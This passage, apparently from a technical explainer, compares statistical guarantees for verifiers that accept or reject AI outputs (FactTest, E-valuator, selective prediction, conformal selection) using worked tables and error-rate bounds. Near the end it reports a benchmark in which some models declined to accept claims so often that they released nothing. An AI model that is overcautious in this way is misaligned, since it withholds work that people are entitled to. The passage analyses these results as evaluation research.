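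In one run of GPT-6-astra, the verifiers accepted every valid solution on 123 tasks, none on 76, and some but not all on only 23. Their average β was 64%. Treating the 1,566 valid solutions as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Treating only the 222 tasks as independent gives about 6 points, because the verifiers usually accept all or none of a task's roughly seven valid solutions, so testing all of them adds little information beyond testing one.

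Verifiers that reject everything also make the average α look better. In the same run, α averaged 5% across all 222 verifiers, but 75 of them rejected every solution. The other 147 had an average α of 7.6% and an average β of 97%. The likelihood ratio is about 13 with or without the 75 verifiers, because leaving them out raises both rates by the same factor.

Correlation between outputs can have a larger effect when an audit finds no errors. Suppose an audit finds no errors in 300 accepted outputs, ten from each of 30 tasks. If the outputs are independent, the upper limit on the accepted-error rate is 1%. If the ten outputs for each task are always all right or all wrong, the audit contains only 30 independent cases, and the limit is about 10%.

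When an audit does find errors, analysts can account for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so for a language model that judged whether pairs of review comments made the same point. The model judged 65,704 pairs, but the comments came from reviews of only 82 papers, so the researchers resampled the papers. They also resampled the judge's measured error rates to account for the uncertainty in those rates. Resampling can't help when an audit finds no errors, because every new sample will also have none.

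### Guarantees about correct or incorrect outputs

Some methods choose a verifier's cutoff so that an error rate stays below a limit with a stated probability. To compare their guarantees, a reader has to know the denominator of each error rate.

*FACTTEST* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) treats accepting a model's answer as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the answer is incorrect. A Type I error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, then means accepting an incorrect answer. The guarantee therefore limits α, the share of incorrect answers that are accepted.

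The method scores a calibration set of incorrect answers and sets the cutoff near the top of those scores. With a limit of 5% and a required confidence of 95%, it needs at least 59 incorrect answers, about the number the rule of three gives. With exactly 59, the system accepts only answers that score higher than all of them, and with fewer it declines every question. The basic guarantee assumes that new incorrect answers resemble the calibration ones, but an extension reweights the calibration data when the questions change in a known way.

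A limit on α alone doesn't limit the accepted-error rate. If 90% of answers are incorrect, α is 5% and β is 50%, then 47% of accepted answers are incorrect. The paper reports that allowing models to decline questions improved accuracy by over 40%, but this is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, make the opposite choice. Their null hypothesis is that an AI agent's final output will be correct, so a Type I error is stopping a run that would have succeeded. The guarantee limits the "false alarm rate" (1 − β), whose denominator is all correct outputs. They note that a user could swap the hypotheses and limit missed failures instead.

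The method uses a verifier to score each step while the agent is running, and estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It stops the run if this ratio exceeds a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the researchers take the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached, so the limit applies to the whole run, however long it is.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues give results for four methods with the false alarm limit set at 40%. The last column adds what the accepted-error rate would be if half of all runs failed:

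| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 22% | 24% |
| Randomized Ville (a cutoff from theory, not calibration) | 41% | 16% | 21% |
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 16% | 29% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated cutoff | 12% | 64% | 42% |

The method in the last row meets the limit by the widest margin, but it accepts the most failing runs and has the highest accepted-error rate. The second method slightly exceeds the limit and has the lowest accepted-error rate. E-valuator catches more failures than the other method that meets the limit, as it was designed to do, but someone who only receives the accepted outputs might prefer the second method.

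### A 1% cutoff with 50% false alarms

Sadhuka and colleagues use a small example to show that an accurate score doesn't control the false alarm rate. The score is perfectly calibrated and takes only two values. Of every 100,000 outputs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. A developer who wants at most 1% false alarms rejects every output with a score of 0.01 or less.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
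|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (score 0.005) | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Accepted (score 0.5) | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 995 | 99,005 | 100,000 |

The verifier rejects 495 of the 995 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of about 50%. The 1% cutoff instead limits the share of rejected outputs that are correct, which is 495 in 99,000, or 0.5%. Correct outputs are so rare that the verifier can reject half of them and they still make up less than 1% of all rejections.

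Acceptance shows the same reversal. The verifier accepts 500 of 99,005 incorrect outputs, so α is 0.5%, but half of what it accepts is wrong. It would therefore meet a 1% limit on α but not a 1% limit on the accepted-error rate.

### Guarantees about accepted outputs

A calibrated score can limit the accepted-error rate if the developer sets a minimum score for acceptance. If the system accepts only outputs that score at least 0.99, at most 1% of accepted outputs will be wrong on average. In the example above, the system would accept nothing.

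Selective prediction, which includes the selective classification described earlier, has this aim. The developer chooses a confidence cutoff to keep the accepted-error rate, called the selective risk, below a target. If the developer fixes a single cutoff in advance, 300 independent accepted outputs with no errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A developer who tries 20 cutoffs and keeps the best one needs about 600 error-free accepted outputs at that cutoff, because each extra cutoff tried is another chance to pass by luck.

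Conformal selection applies a similar idea to a batch. It selects a subset of new outputs by comparing their scores with those of labelled ones, and it limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected outputs that are wrong, averaged over batches. An empty selection counts as zero error by convention, so a procedure that selects nothing in nine batches out of ten, and only wrong outputs in the tenth, has a false discovery rate of 10%.

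With the accepted-error share that CompCRC limits for escalation cascades, the guarantees divide up as follows:

| Guarantee | Rate it limits | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| FactTest | False-accept rate (α) | Incorrect outputs |
| E-valuator | False-rejection rate (1 − β) | Correct outputs |
| Selective prediction | Accepted-error rate | Accepted outputs |
| Conformal selection | Expected accepted-error rate | Selected outputs |
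| CompCRC | Accepted-error share | All outputs |

If a generator starts to make more errors of the same kinds, FactTest's limit still holds, but a limit on the accepted-error rate may not. An operator who needs the latter has to recalibrate when the work gets harder.

The acceptance rate can turn a limit on α into a limit on the accepted-error rate, even if the operator doesn't know the base error rate. Suppose α is at most 5%. Then, on average, at most one incorrect output passes for every 19 that the verifier rejects. If it rejects 2,600 of 10,000 outputs, at most about 137 of the 7,400 accepted outputs are wrong, or 1.8%. In general:

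accepted-error rate ≤ (α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − *a*) / *a*)

The limit is 5.3% at an acceptance rate of 50%, but it rises to 100% at 5%, where the guarantee no longer restricts how many accepted outputs are wrong.

### Why an accepted-error rate needs the acceptance rate beside it

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, tests whether groups of AI agents that criticize one another's work can filter out false scientific claims. It covers five models and three kinds of claim, and its main measure is the false discovery rate. In many conditions the models answered "Uncertain" instead of accepting a claim, which left the rate undefined. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 75%.

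Neither result can be interpreted without the acceptance rate. Where the error rate among accepted outputs was undefined, the system had released no claims, true or false. If researchers leave such conditions out of an average, a model's score will reflect only the conditions in which it released claims.

The 75% is just as ambiguous on its own. Since GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything, about 75% of the claims it saw must have been false, and its verdicts added almost no information. If instead 99% of the claims were false and 25% of those a verifier accepted were true, that verifier would have the same false discovery rate of 75% but a likelihood ratio of 33.
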